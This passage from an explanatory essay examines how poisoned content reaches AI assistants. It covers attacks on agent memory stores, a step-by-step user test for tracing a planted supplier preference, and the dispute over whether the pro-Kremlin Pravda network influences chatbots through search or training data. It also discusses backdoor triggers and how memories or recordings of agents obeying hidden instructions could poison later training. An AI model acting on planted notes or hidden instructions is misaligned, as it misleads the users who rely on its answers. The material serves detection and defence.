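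Deletion is also harder than the table suggests, because agents write new notes based on old ones. In Yang and colleagues' tests of A-MEM with the tuned attack, 63% of the retrievals that contained poison included text the agent had written or rewritten in a later session. Deleting only the original note would have missed that text. *Ask, Forget, Repair* found that withdrawing everything from a bad source works only if the agent's notes still record which source they came from.

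### Telling the routes apart

A user who notices a suspicious preference can often find its source by asking again with the outside text switched off:

1. Ask the question about 20 times with the usual settings, starting a new conversation each time, and count how often the preference appears.
2. Switch off saved memory, past conversations, personal instructions, web search and connected documents, then repeat the test.
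3. If the preference fades, switch the sources back on one at a time until it returns.
4. Read what that source supplied, remove the suspicious text and ask again.

Suppose the assistant recommends the supplier 18 times out of 20 with everything on and 7 times out of 20 with everything off. If the count rises to 17 with only saved memory on, a saved note is the likely cause. One answer per setting would not be enough, because an assistant's answers vary.

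If the model still favours a supplier with memory and all other optional features turned off, the preference probably comes from the weights or from the developer's hidden instructions, which users usually can't remove. This doesn't prove that the training data was poisoned, because honest training text can also favour a supplier.

If the preference fades when search is switched off, the weights could still be involved. A web page might contain the trigger for a backdoor, and switching off search would remove the trigger but not the backdoor. A tester could give the same page to an unrelated model. If that model also shows the preference, the text is probably persuasive without any backdoor. If it doesn't, the result is less clear, because models differ in how easily a text influences them.

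### The Pravda network

The same test could help settle a dispute about Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* goes further, stating that the articles enter the chatbots' training data.

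Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, argue that the chatbots mostly find the articles through search. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim. 8% cited Pravda sites, but just four answers used those citations to support false claims. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, answering narrow questions that matched Pravda stories and had little coverage elsewhere. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

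The citations are good evidence that the chatbots were reading Pravda pages as they answered. The narrow range of affected questions is weaker evidence. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful poisoning of training data to affect answers to many kinds of question, but an untriggered bias should also be strongest where little honest text competes with it.

The timing is another reason to doubt that training explains the early results. DFRLab found only 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024, four months before NewsGuard's report. Private crawlers may have collected more, and Common Crawl may have had more in other languages. By November 2025 the number of English-language articles in Common Crawl was about 40,000, so newer models have had much more opportunity to learn from the network.

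DFRLab also tested whether propaganda had reached the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. It gave the model the opening of a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model continued the article almost word for word. The model had no web search in this test, so the text must have come from its weights. This shows that the model had memorised one article, but not that it would present the claim as true. DFRLab could not reproduce articles from a second Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab also could not properly test Pravda, because most of the network's articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

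Some developers already take the risk seriously. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the Pravda network and other sanctioned or blacklisted sites from a model's training data.

More recent evidence about a different Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, also points to search. According to InternetUA (2026), the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models and found that about one in six supported or amplified the foundation's claims. In one case, a model from the French company Mistral cited an article by the foundation as its source.

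For now, web search explains the observed Pravda answers better than training does. Researchers could test this by turning search off and asking the same questions of models trained on data from 2025 or later. If the models still repeated the false claims, researchers could look for Pravda articles in an open model's training data, then train two small models, one with those articles and one without.

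### When stored text becomes training data

Poison can also pass from a memory store into the weights if a model is trained on saved memories. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of shared memory, in which users share their saved memories, but the setting's name suggests that the shared material helps train later models.

Suppose a planted note about the printer supplier influences an answer in one of every 1,000 conversations that users share. A fine-tuning set of 100,000 shared conversations would contain about 100 of these. Souly and colleagues implanted a triggered behaviour in GPT-3.5 Turbo with no more than that many poisoned examples. But other conversations about printers would dilute a general preference for the supplier.

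Recordings of an agent's actions could also carry poison into training data. Boisvert and colleagues showed that training on recordings of one agent obeying hidden instructions could leave a lasting weakness in the trained agents. An agent with a poisoned memory could keep producing such recordings from its own notes, without encountering the hostile page again.

A model with a planted preference could also poison the memory store by saving notes that favour the supplier, and those notes would remain after the developer replaced the model. The developer would then have to check both the store and the training data to remove the poison. Deleting a note does not remove the conversations it has already influenced, so a developer who trains on users' conversations would need a record of which notes the assistant had read in each one.
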